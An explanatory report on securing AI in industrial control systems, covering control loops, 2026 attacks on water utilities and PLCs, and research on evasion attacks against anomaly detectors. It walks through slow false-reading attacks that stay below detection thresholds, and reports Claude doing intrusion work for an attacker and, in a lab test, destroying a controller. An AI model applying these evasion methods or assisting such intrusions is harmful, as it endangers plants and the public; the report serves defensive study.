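# Cybersecurity of AI in Industrial Systems and Critical Infrastructure

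## Industrial control systems and the AI inside them

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. OT runs the pumps of a waterworks, the switches of an electricity grid, the robots of a car factory and the signals of a railway. Factories have used early forms of AI for more than 40 years, though only for a handful of tasks, according to the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*. Operators now also use models that learn from the plant's own data to forecast demand, detect failing machines and sometimes adjust the machinery. An AI component is a trained model, with the data and software it needs, within a larger industrial system. Its security matters because someone who can mislead the model may be able to overflow a tank or black out a district.

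### The control loop

Suppose a waterworks pumps treated water up to a storage tank on a hill. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a set point, the level the engineers want. If the water is too low, the controller sends a command to an actuator, a device that produces physical movement, in this case the pump motor. As water flows in and the level rises, the sensor sends a new reading and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output (the level) feeds back into the input. In an open loop, the pump would follow a fixed setting whatever the level, and in manual mode, a person would check the level and control the pump.

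Operators watch the loop on a screen called a human-machine interface, which shows current and past readings, displays alarms, and lets them change the set point. The operator and the controller both act on the reading without seeing the water itself, so if the reading is wrong, both will do the wrong thing.

The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or motors according to a stored program. Sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens together form an industrial control system (ICS). Operational technology (OT) is a broader term that also covers systems such as building ventilation and electronic door locks. When equipment is spread across a region, as pumping stations are, the operator uses supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), a system that gathers readings at a control centre and sends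 out commands. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US standards institute's handbook on the subject, gives an example in which the centre polls its field sites every 5 or 60 seconds. Meanwhile, the PLC at each site runs the local control loop. The plant stores past sensor readings and events in a database called a historian, an obvious source of training data.

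Control loops can also be layered, with cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes. One loop's measurement can determine the set point of another, so a wrong value in a higher loop reaches the lower loops as a valid instruction.

Many hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors and controllers whose only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. These systems are typical of refineries, chemical works and nuclear sites. In the waterworks, a float switch that cuts the pump when the tank is about to overflow would do the same job on a small scale. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such control and protection systems working correctly. Designers used to keep the safety system physically separate from everything else. Stouffer and colleagues note that some modern designs let it communicate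 with the ordinary control system, which is convenient but gives up some of that separation.

### Where AI sits: the Purdue model

Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies from seven countries, matches AI uses to each level. The waterworks column is an added illustration.

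| Level | Equipment | In the waterworks | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump motor | Source of data for training models and for spotting significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units (controllers at outlying sites) | PLC beside the pump | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
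| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens and distributed control systems (the single-site counterpart of SCADA) | Control-room screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians and production-management software | Historian | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Planning and billing | Language models and agents for workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

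The agencies call these uses "established and potential", so the table includes uses that plants may not have adopted. Predictive models, which turn readings into a forecast or a classification, are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which produce text in answer to text, are typically kept to levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data that the plant has exported. One reason is that developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same question can get different answers, whereas many control tasks need the same response every time and on time.

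Real networks are less neatly separated than the model. The security company Forescout found that OT devices often share network segments with other business equipment (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). AI tends to blur the levels further. A supplier may train an AI model in the cloud on data from the historian and then install it on a PLC, so one component spans almost every level. CISA and its partners also note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work.

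### Observing, advising and acting

A model's security risk depends more on what it can do than on which level it occupies. Some models only observe, such as an anomaly detector, which learns normal plant behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it, or a camera system that looks for bad welds. An attacker who defeats one of these models can hide problems from the plant's operators, but still needs some other way to move a valve.

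Other AI systems advise people. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for the electricity industry, has built a control-room tool called aLLarMa. EPRI (2026) says that grid operators can ask it questions in plain English, and that it ranks alarms and summarises the state of the network. Demand forecasting often belongs in this group too. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists improving forecasts and dispatching energy resources (choosing which ones run and when) among the tasks AI could help with. To affect equipment through an advisory system, an attacker has to mislead the operator, who may or may not catch a bad recommendation. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely on AI can overlook problems it fails to detect, and can lose the skill of running the plant without it.

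Some AI systems send commands to equipment with no person in between. The OECD's examples include models that tune injection pressure in near real time to reduce rejects, and systems that detect a person near heavy machinery and switch it off. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) wrote that operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring AI agents (software that chooses and carries out actions on its own) in mining and in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, and so has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but the joint guidance raises the same concern and recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop.

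The boundaries between forecasting, recommending and acting can shift in use. If a forecast feeds directly into an automatic schedule, the forecasting model is effectively taking actions, even if its supplier describes it only as a forecasting tool. An operator who has accepted thousands of correct recommendations may not check the next one carefully.

### How widespread it is

Few good figures exist on industrial AI use, and the most reliable come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, as cited in the OECD chapter. In 2024, 10.6% of EU manufacturers with at least ten employees used AI, up from 7% in 2021. Only 2.8% used it for production processes, a category that includes predictive maintenance and quality control, though the share was 10.7% in oil refining and 7.6% in pharmaceuticals. The closest official measure of AI that controls equipment is the share of manufacturers using it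 to move machines autonomously, such as robots and drones, which was 1.5%. That figure excludes models that dose chemicals or adjust a furnace.

These figures are becoming outdated. Eurostat found that the share of firms using AI across all sectors rose from 13.5% in 2024 to about 20% in 2025 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025). For the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share of firms using AI in a business function at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026. The share is 32% when weighted by employment, so large employers use AI at a much higher rate. Manufacturing is in the lower half of sectors for AI use, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same national survey.

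Vendors' surveys report much higher AI use. In a survey of more than 1,000 OT decision-makers by Cisco, which sells network equipment, and Sapio Research, 61% of industrial organisations had AI in live operations, though only 20% considered it mature (RCR Wireless, 2026). IBM's *Utilities in the AI era* reports that more than two in five utilities use AI for tasks such as predictive maintenance and outage management. Much of the gap probably comes from who answered, since Eurostat covers all firms with ten or more employees, while a firm with an "OT decision-maker" is likely to be big and already automated. Regulators also lack complete information. New York's utility regulator has ordered the state's utilities to file a full inventory of their AI uses, Utility Dive reported.

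Manufacturers get most of their AI from outside suppliers, according to the OECD. About 6% of EU manufacturers used off-the-shelf AI products in 2024, and fewer than 2% developed their own. This matters for security because a typical plant that uses AI relies on a model whose training its staff did not see.

### Why office security does not simply carry over

An office security team mostly protects data and can usually tolerate a short outage. In OT, human safety comes first and keeping the process running comes second. Stouffer and colleagues write that a security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. For example, locking the login screen after three wrong passwords, which is sensible on a laptop, is dangerous on a console that an operator needs during an emergency.

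Availability has this rank partly because failures spread. In a possible scenario described by Stouffer and colleagues, a fault in the microwave links of a grid's SCADA system leaves operators unable to monitor or control the grid, which could take a large generating unit offline. A substation then loses power, the imbalance triggers further failures, and the resulting blackout reaches the water treatment plants and pipelines that depend on the grid. How much protection a system needs depends on its criticality, which is how much harm would follow if it failed or were misused. The industrial security standard IEC 62443 grades protection in security levels from 1 to 4.

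Falling back on manual operation is difficult. The SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, surveyed 696 practitioners in 2026. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production manually for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. Every security chief in a smaller companion sample expected the plant to keep running. In the main survey, 72% of incidents led to downtime, and the share of respondents reporting an effect on safety rose from 8% to 13% in a year, according to Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*.

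OT also lasts longer than office equipment, commonly 10 to 15 years and sometimes more, compared with three to five. It often runs on operating systems that no vendor still supports, and older controllers may lack the memory or computing power for encryption or even for proper error logs. An office can install a patch overnight, but in OT both the vendor and the plant need to test it, it may require fresh validation, and it often has to wait for a shutdown that the plant schedules days or weeks ahead. Control networks carry modest amounts of data, but a late message can be as bad as a missing one, so a security tool that slows traffic by inspecting it can cause a fault.

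AI is hard to fit into industrial control systems. A model loses accuracy as the plant changes, an effect called drift, so it needs regular updates, which these systems are designed to avoid. It may also respond too slowly for the control loop it serves, particularly if it runs in the cloud.

### Three ways AI and attacks meet

Three terms come from research on machine learning security. An evasion attack changes the inputs to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output. A poisoning attack corrupts a model or its training data before the model is used, so that it behaves wrongly. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user.

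All of these are attacks on AI, because they target the model's own behaviour. At the waterworks, an attacker might feed the anomaly detector plausible false readings so that it raises no alarm while the tank overflows. An attack can also pass through AI to other equipment. If the waterworks gives an assistant permission to change pump settings, an intruder who gains control of the assistant also gains that permission and can reach the PLC through it. SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) singles out a version of this exposure, cloud-connected AI with write access to control systems.

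Attacks carried out with AI's help are a separate problem, because the attacker supplies the AI and the target can be a plant that has none. In an isolated laboratory, the consultancy Booz Allen set AI models against industrial networks in eight scenarios. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective and got from a compromise at the network's edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes. Defending against such attacks is largely a matter of general OT security, with less time to respond.

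The subject here is attacks on AI and attacks that pass through AI. An intruder might use an AI agent to break in and then send false readings to the plant's anomaly detector. Those readings would still be an attack on AI.

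## Who attacks industrial systems and how they reach the AI

Public reports from 2026 describe several attacks on industrial systems in detail but contain very little about AI components. The attackers mostly wanted to disrupt equipment, steal data or get attention, but some gained control of equipment that an AI component would take its readings from.

### The attackers and what they gained

In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA and five other US agencies report that a state-linked group has disrupted programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at government facilities, waterworks and energy companies since at least March 2026. The group used the manufacturers' programming software to connect over the internet to badly configured controllers. It copied the controllers' project files, which contain their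 programs and settings, then altered or deleted parts of the logic and changed the data on operator screens. Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without the operators knowing. At one site, the attackers kept the program's normal functions but added logic that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. A few victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss.

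Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found that the group had spent 18 months assembling more than 65 rented servers with commercial engineering software, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). The group needed no custom malware, and its traffic could pass for an engineer's normal work.

In late July 2026, attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of exposed PLCs at US water utilities, locking operators out. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, some involving flooding or a loss of water pressure, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026) reported that the treatment plant's pump stopped in Braham, Minnesota,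 a town of about 1,700 people, and that workers took a couple of hours to restore the flow by running the pump manually. CISA counted more than 100 exposed water systems targeted that month, most commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

The FBI and EPA named no attacker. An anonymous expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the July attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but the US government had not officially attributed them by mid-August. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, suggested to McLaughlin that Iran wanted to show it could cut off water to military sites and data centres, and to weaken Americans' trust in their government. Other states may prefer to save their access for later. US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a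 Chinese-linked group that hides in infrastructure networks and could cause disruption during a conflict.

Criminals usually want money, which they can get by selling stolen data or demanding a ransom. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. One victim was Monterrey's water and drainage utility. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the intruder was looking for data to steal until learning that the utility's network also offered a possible way into its OT. The intruder tried to get into the OT but failed. No one has established who the intruder was, so calling them a criminal is an inference from the theft.

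Activists attack industrial systems to get attention, but a crude slogan on a screen doesn't reliably show who the attacker is or what resources they have. In November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices and put anti-Israel messages on the screens of Israeli-made controllers. The FBI describes CyberAv3ngers as a persona used by people affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard, and Palo Alto Networks' researchers link the same group to the more serious tampering of 2026.

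Insiders already have access and often know the process. At a plant with an anomaly detector, they might also know which alarms the staff routinely ignore. In the classic case, in 2000, a man who had worked for the installer of a sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used radio equipment to send commands to the system and spilled hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage. None of the 2026 attacks described here involved a reported insider.

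### Routes to an AI component

In the waterworks, a sensor and PLC produce a reading, the historian stores it, and software passes it to the anomaly detector and turns the detector's output into an alarm. An attacker who gets in anywhere along this path can change the result without altering the model. The table shows the access an attacker could gain through each route, though the exact access depends on how the plant has set up its network and accounts.

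| Route | What the attacker could read | What the attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed PLC or modem | Live readings, control program, alarm limits | Readings the detector receives; the pump itself |
| Stolen remote access | Whatever the engineer or contractor can see | Whatever that account can change, perhaps including the detector's settings |
| Office network | Exported plant data, manuals, stored passwords | Forecasts and reports; plant equipment only if a path leads into OT |
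| Vendor's cloud | The plant's data and model, perhaps other customers' too | The model or its next update |
| Historian | Years of normal and abnormal plant behaviour | Training data; any readings the detector takes from the historian |
| Software around the model | Inputs, outputs and alarm thresholds | Thresholds, units and the alarms themselves |

Exposed devices are the best-documented route, and what an attacker can achieve through them depends on where the false value enters. If an intruder changes the water level only on the operator's screen, a detector that reads directly from the PLC still gets the true level and may raise an alarm. If the intruder changes the value inside the PLC, the operator and the detector both get the same false reading. A lockout like those in July can instead leave a model with no data from a controller that has dropped off the network.

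Remote access often belongs to an outside company. In one instance, the Iranian-affiliated group installed remote access software on victims' modems. After the July attacks, the FBI and EPA noted that several victims had similar network set-ups provided by third parties, so an attacker who found one weakness could reuse it at other customers. Similarly, if a supplier maintains AI detectors at fifty waterworks through a single account, someone who steals the password might be able to turn down the alarms at all fifty.

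The Monterrey case shows how an attacker can come through the office network. For *AI in the Breach*, Dragos analysed more than 350 artefacts from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The intruder got into the office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passed data between the OT and office systems, and identified it as a valuable target although the intruder had given it no information about OT. It then ran an automated password-guessing attack, which failed, and Dragos found no further evidence of an OT breach. An AI tool in the office would probably get its plant data from a server like this. An intruder who got past the login might have been able to read or alter that data, and perhaps send commands, since the server's platform could also control equipment.

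The 2026 reports describe no successful attack on industrial AI through a vendor's cloud or a historian. A vendor's cloud could be the most damaging route, because an attacker there could tamper with a model before the plant receives it. A historian is valuable even to an attacker who can only read it. Help Net Security argues that the main thing stopping attackers from wrecking plants is a lack of process knowledge, which takes years to acquire. A historian contains much of the raw material for that knowledge, such as how fast a tank normally fills and how the pressure changes when a pump starts. An attacker could use these records to fake readings that look normal.

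Attackers may not need AI expertise to compromise the software around the model. An anomaly detector typically scores each set of readings and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. An attacker who can edit the settings file could set that threshold too high for any score to exceed. The model would still produce correct scores, so a test of its accuracy would not reveal the change.

### AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers

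In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and two other agencies warned of attackers using AI to write their tools. The advisory came out on 19 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). The attackers search for Siemens S7 controllers that are exposed to the internet and have outdated software or weak passwords. They use AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to get into the controllers. The scripts can read and write a controller's memory, configuration and control program. The targets are mostly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings, and include controllers designed for safety functions.

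The agencies judge that the attackers are probably studying their targets and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. An attacker who can write to a controller's memory could also change the readings that an AI component receives, though the agencies mention no attempts to do this.

The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools, but they give no measurements. They also name no attacker, report no disruption and do not explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief now at a device security company, says in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) that AI lets attackers carry out more routine attacks, and do so faster. His account fits the advisory, because the scripts exploit flaws that were already public. A controller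 that no one can reach from the internet is much harder to attack, whether a person or a model wrote the script.

### The September controller test

Forescout tested a harder task, as Jones (2026) reported on 1 September in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*. Its researchers already had a working attack on one model of industrial controller, made by the German company WAGO, and wanted to see whether AI could adapt it to a similar model with the same known flaw. They gave Claude the original attack, the second controller's software, a physical controller to test on, and analysis tools. Claude had no source code and could not see inside the device as it ran.

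With a lot of help, Claude ran its own code on the second controller without a password. The researchers had to steer it away from dead ends, supply missing technical context and switch from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Opus 4.6. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage. Once Claude had solved the main problem, it went from a harmless test to two working programs for the controller in 12 minutes. The researchers then asked for a way to keep controlling the device remotely. During that attempt, one of Claude's programs overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and destroyed the device.

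Forescout accepts that the same researcher could probably have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI, and without losing the controller. The test covered one flaw and one target, and had no control group of people working without AI. It is also weak evidence of what the best available AI can do. Despite the "frontier AI" in the headline, Forescout did not use Mythos or GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own examples of frontier models. Stronger models would probably need less help.

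The test is consistent with the August advisory because the two involve different tasks. The scripts in the advisory use freely available software libraries to communicate with controllers through a documented protocol. Forescout's task required precise knowledge of how one device arranges its memory, and a small mistake could crash the device. AI can make the first kind of attack easy, while the second still needs an expert. The first kind is the more urgent problem for a plant that has left its controllers exposed to the internet.

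### Whether anyone has attacked the AI itself

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed attack on the AI part of an industrial system. The government warnings about the Iranian campaign, the July lockouts and the Siemens controllers do not mention one, and neither does Dragos's account of Monterrey. AI was the attacker's tool in both Monterrey and the Forescout test, which the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists as *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) and *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026).

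The closest precedent is the Iranian-affiliated group's tampering with control logic and displays. If any of those plants fed a model data from the altered systems, the attackers may have misled it without knowing it was there. The agencies do not say whether any of the victims used AI.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. To detect an attack, an operator would need a record of what the model received and an independent record of what was physically happening. Few operators keep the first, and controllers often store little. State officials told McLaughlin that they still have poor visibility into local water systems. An attack on a model can also look like an ordinary fault. If the detector misses an overflow, the staff may blame a bad sensor or a model that needs retraining, and replace it without looking for an intruder. Even changes to a control program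 can be hard to spot. At least one July victim found altered project files only after noticing differences in the logic across several sites.

Operators may also keep quiet about what they find. The July attacks stopped pumps and prompted public warnings to boil water, yet the first national count came about a month later, after reports had emerged state by state. A manipulated forecast that cost a company some money would be much easier to keep private. The OECD's monitor relies on news articles, so it would miss unpublicized cases.

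If operators detect, correctly identify and publish only 5% of attacks on AI components, and each case is independent, the probability that ten attacks would leave no public record is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. The 5% is invented, but if the true rate is close to it, a handful of attacks could easily have gone unreported.

Such attacks are probably rare. Few plants use AI in production, according to the Eurostat figures, and most of those that do could be attacked in simpler ways. The July attackers went after exposed devices, some of which still had their default passwords. They also locked operators out, which is immediately obvious, and made no effort to hide what they had done. Deceiving an anomaly detector makes more sense for an attacker who needs time, for example to wear out a pump slowly or to stay in the network until a war begins.

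## False sensor readings that fool AI monitoring

An attacker who can alter a plant's sensor readings can try to send false values that an anomaly detector will classify as normal while the real process goes wrong. Researchers have carried out these evasion attacks many times on recorded plant data and a few times on small working plants. The same weakness probably exists in full-size plants, but the reported success rates depend heavily on how the researchers ran their tests.

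### How an anomaly detector works

A typical detector calculates an expected value for each sensor. Forecasting models predict the next reading from earlier ones. Reconstruction models, such as neural networks called autoencoders, take in the latest readings and reproduce them as output. Engineers train these models only on normal operation, so the models reproduce normal readings accurately and unusual ones badly. This training also requires no recordings of attacks, which few plants have and which are dangerous to create.

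The detector then calculates the residual, the gap between the measured and expected values:

r = |measured − predicted|

If r exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

A plant with dozens of sensors needs a way to combine their residuals. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) attacked a detector that averages the squared residuals of all its sensors into one score. Its designers set the threshold so that 99.5% of the scores in the training data fell below it. The detector also averages the score over several time steps to reduce false alarms. Because of this averaging, a brief jump, or a large residual on one sensor among dozens, may not trigger an alarm.

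Other detectors check rules, called invariants, that always hold in normal operation. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on industrial intrusion detection, gives the example of a tank whose inlet valve should never be open when the water is at its maximum level.

Much of this research relies on Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a plant with 51 sensors and actuators that treats about 19 litres of water a minute. The water passes through six stages, including fine filtration, removal of chlorine with ultraviolet light, and reverse osmosis. For the best-known dataset, from 2015, researchers recorded every signal once a second during seven days of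 normal operation and four days in which they carried out 36 attacks. Some attacks were meant to overflow or empty a tank, others to burst pipes or stop the filtration.

### A worked example

Suppose the pump at a waterworks is off for the night, nobody is drawing water, and the level in the hill tank stands at 300 cm. The detector receives a reading every minute, predicts that the next reading will equal the last one, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 0.5 cm.

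An attacker who controls the level reading lowers it by a further 0.4 cm each minute. The residual stays at 0.4 cm, so the detector raises no alarm. After an hour the reported level is 276 cm, which is 24 cm below the true level. The detector fails because it bases each prediction on a reading that the attacker has already changed.

The damage comes later, when the pump starts. If the controller stops the pump at a reported level of 380 cm, the true level would be 404 cm, and a tank with a 400 cm rim would overflow.

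A running sum gives the detector some memory:

S = max(0, S + r − 0.1)

Each minute, the detector adds the residual to S and subtracts 0.1 as an allowance for ordinary sensor noise. S cannot fall below zero, and the detector raises an alarm when S is above 3. Under the same attack, S grows by 0.3 a minute, so it reaches exactly 3 after ten minutes and triggers the alarm at minute 11, when the reported level is 4.4 cm wrong.

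The attacker can respond by slowing down. If the false level moves by only 0.1 cm a minute, the residual equals the allowance and S stays at zero. The error still grows by 6 cm an hour, so it reaches 24 cm in four hours instead of one. The engineers could reduce the allowance, but then ordinary noise would accumulate in S and cause false alarms.

A better check would compare the level with the flow meters. If the tank has a surface of 50 square metres, a fall of 6 cm in an hour means 3 cubic metres of water have left, yet the outlet meter shows no flow. This check works only if the detector compares totals over hours, because the discrepancy in a single minute is 50 litres, which the meter's error might hide. It also fails if the attacker controls the flow meter.

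### Why this differs from fooling an image classifier

The best-known evasion attacks add faint noise to a picture so that a model mislabels it. The attacker can usually change any pixel but has to keep the changes too small for a person to notice. In a plant, an intruder who takes over one controller may be able to falsify only a handful of readings, because pumping stations may be kilometres apart, each with its own PLC. But the changes to those readings can be large, as long as the new values are plausible.

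The false values also have to agree with the plant's other readings. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack in which a tank's reported level suddenly changes. Freezing the reading at its original value doesn't hide the attack, because that value no longer fits the other readings.

The attacker also has to work in real time, unlike someone altering a fixed picture. A plant produces new readings every second or so, and the attacker can't take back the old ones. If the detector is a forecasting model, every false reading also changes its next prediction. Zizzo and colleagues found that a change calculated to reduce the residual could increase it once the prediction had updated, so they needed a search method that tested how much to change the readings at each step.

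### The first experiments

Erba and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. Their white-box attacker knew everything about the detector, including its thresholds, and could try out false readings on a copy before sending them. Their black-box attacker knew only that the plant used some kind of deep learning. This attacker intercepted normal readings, trained an autoencoder on them, and passed abnormal readings through it so that they came out looking normal. The method works without access to the detector because the autoencoder and the detector both learn how the plant normally behaves.

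The researchers used two datasets. BATADAL is a simulated water network with 43 sensor signals, and WADI is a real water distribution testbed in Singapore, from which they used 82 signals. They measured recall, the share of attack time steps that the detector flags, so lower recall is better for the attacker.

| What the attacker does | Recall, BATADAL | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 0.60 | 0.68 |
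| Replays old normal data on all sensors | 0 | 0.07 |
| White-box attack on all sensors | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Black-box attack on all sensors | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replays old data on one controller's sensors | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| White-box attack on one controller's sensors | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Black-box attack on one controller's sensors | 0.34 | 0.36 |

An attacker who controls every sensor doesn't need AI to hide an attack, because replaying old readings works at least as well. Replay is unreliable when the attacker controls only some sensors, because the old readings conflict with current readings from the others. In one BATADAL test, replaying a chosen subset of sensors raised more alarms than making no attempt to hide the attack, until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 sensors. The white-box attack needed much less access and reduced the detector's recall to 0.12 with control of just four of WADI's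 82 sensors.

Erba and colleagues also ran the attacks live on the WADI testbed, simulating an attacker who could alter all the readings. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when the readings were unaltered, and none when either attack was used to conceal them.

Zizzo and colleagues set a stricter goal of avoiding any alarm throughout an attack. They built a forecasting detector for SWaT and assumed that the attacker knew everything about it and how the plant would behave during the attack, apart from random sensor noise. When the detector monitored 12 sensors, it caught 24 attacks, and the attacker could hide 23 of them by falsifying an average of 2.87 sensors. When it monitored 26 sensors and actuators, it caught 29 attacks, and the attacker could hide 27 of them by falsifying an average of 3.74. One of their methods was to send the detector's own predictions back to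 it as if they were measurements, which makes the residual on those sensors zero.

The researchers then trained a second detector with the same design and data and tried the same false readings on it. At the plant with 12 sensors, 18 of the 23 attacks that had worked on the first detector also worked on the second, but at the plant with 26 signals, only 15 of 27 did. An attacker with a slightly wrong copy of the detector would therefore have risked setting off an alarm, especially at the plant with more monitoring.

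Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems*, studied two models that learn from labelled examples of attacks, using data from a small power-system testbed. They assumed the attacker was an insider, a chief network engineer who had the data and knew which measurements the detector used, but didn't know its exact algorithm. The most effective attacks lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, by 6 percentage points for one model and 11 for the other.

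Those falls are modest, but the models were already poor, with F1 scores of only 0.61 and 0.60 on the untouched test data. On the same data, the first model missed 46% of the malicious samples and flagged 38% of the harmless ones. Some of the altered samples were easier to detect than the originals. The technique for altering them also came from image recognition and has no built-in check that the new readings are physically possible for a grid. Anthi and colleagues show more convincingly that retraining on altered samples helped, although they warn that no one can anticipate every attack.

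### Newer attacks and defences

More recent work has turned to slow attacks and real industrial hardware. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a liquid-mixing testbed with commercial controllers and network equipment. They used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to train an attacking AI, rewarding it for harming the process without being detected. The AI learned to make small, well-timed disturbances that gradually wore out equipment and spoiled the mixture.

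The attacks cut the recall of five kinds of neural-network detector by 17% to 28% when the attacker had little information about the detector, by 29% to 69% with partial information, and by up to 99.95% with full information. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to work best in processes such as blending and dosing, where normal variation can hide small delays. The method would be harder to use in fast motion control or safety loops. They did not test it against detectors that check invariants.

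An attacker may also want to distort the output of a second model that uses the same sensors, for example to make a worn pump look healthy. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, using recorded data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Their detector caught 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. They also paired groups of one to four channels with each of four models that estimate the condition of the rig's parts. However, in 64.7% of these pairings, some small change to the channels would alter the model's estimate without altering the detector's residuals, at least to a first approximation.

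Suppose a tank has two level sensors. The detector checks only the difference between their readings, while a second model uses their average. If an attacker raises both readings by 1 cm, the difference stays the same but the average rises by 1 cm. A random change would almost certainly alter the difference, so testing the detector with random changes would make it look much safer than it is.

Chebolu and colleagues turn this into a score, Γ:

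Γ = the smallest possible ‖Jb‖ such that u·b = 1

Here b is the changes the attacker makes to the sensors, Jb is the resulting change in the detector's residuals, and u·b is the resulting change in the second model's output. Γ is therefore the least evidence an attacker must leave per unit of harm. In the tank example, J is (1, −1), u is (½, ½) and b is (1, 1), so Jb and Γ are both zero. On the rig, the blind spots came from a detector that kept only 8 of 85 possible directions of change. A version that kept all 85 had no complete blind spots, though an attacker can still use a direction that the detector registers only faintly.

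Defenders have tried training their models on simulated attacks. Mustafa and colleagues generated 112,480 altered attack samples, trained models on them along with normal data, and reported 95% accuracy on SWaT's recorded attacks. That figure is less impressive than it looks because only about 12% of the test data comes from attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 88% accurate. The researchers also made the altered samples from the same attack recordings they used for the test.

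Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, train an attacking AI and a detector against each other in a simulated plant, so the detector encounters new attacks as it improves. They report that this made the detector better at catching attacks it had not seen before.

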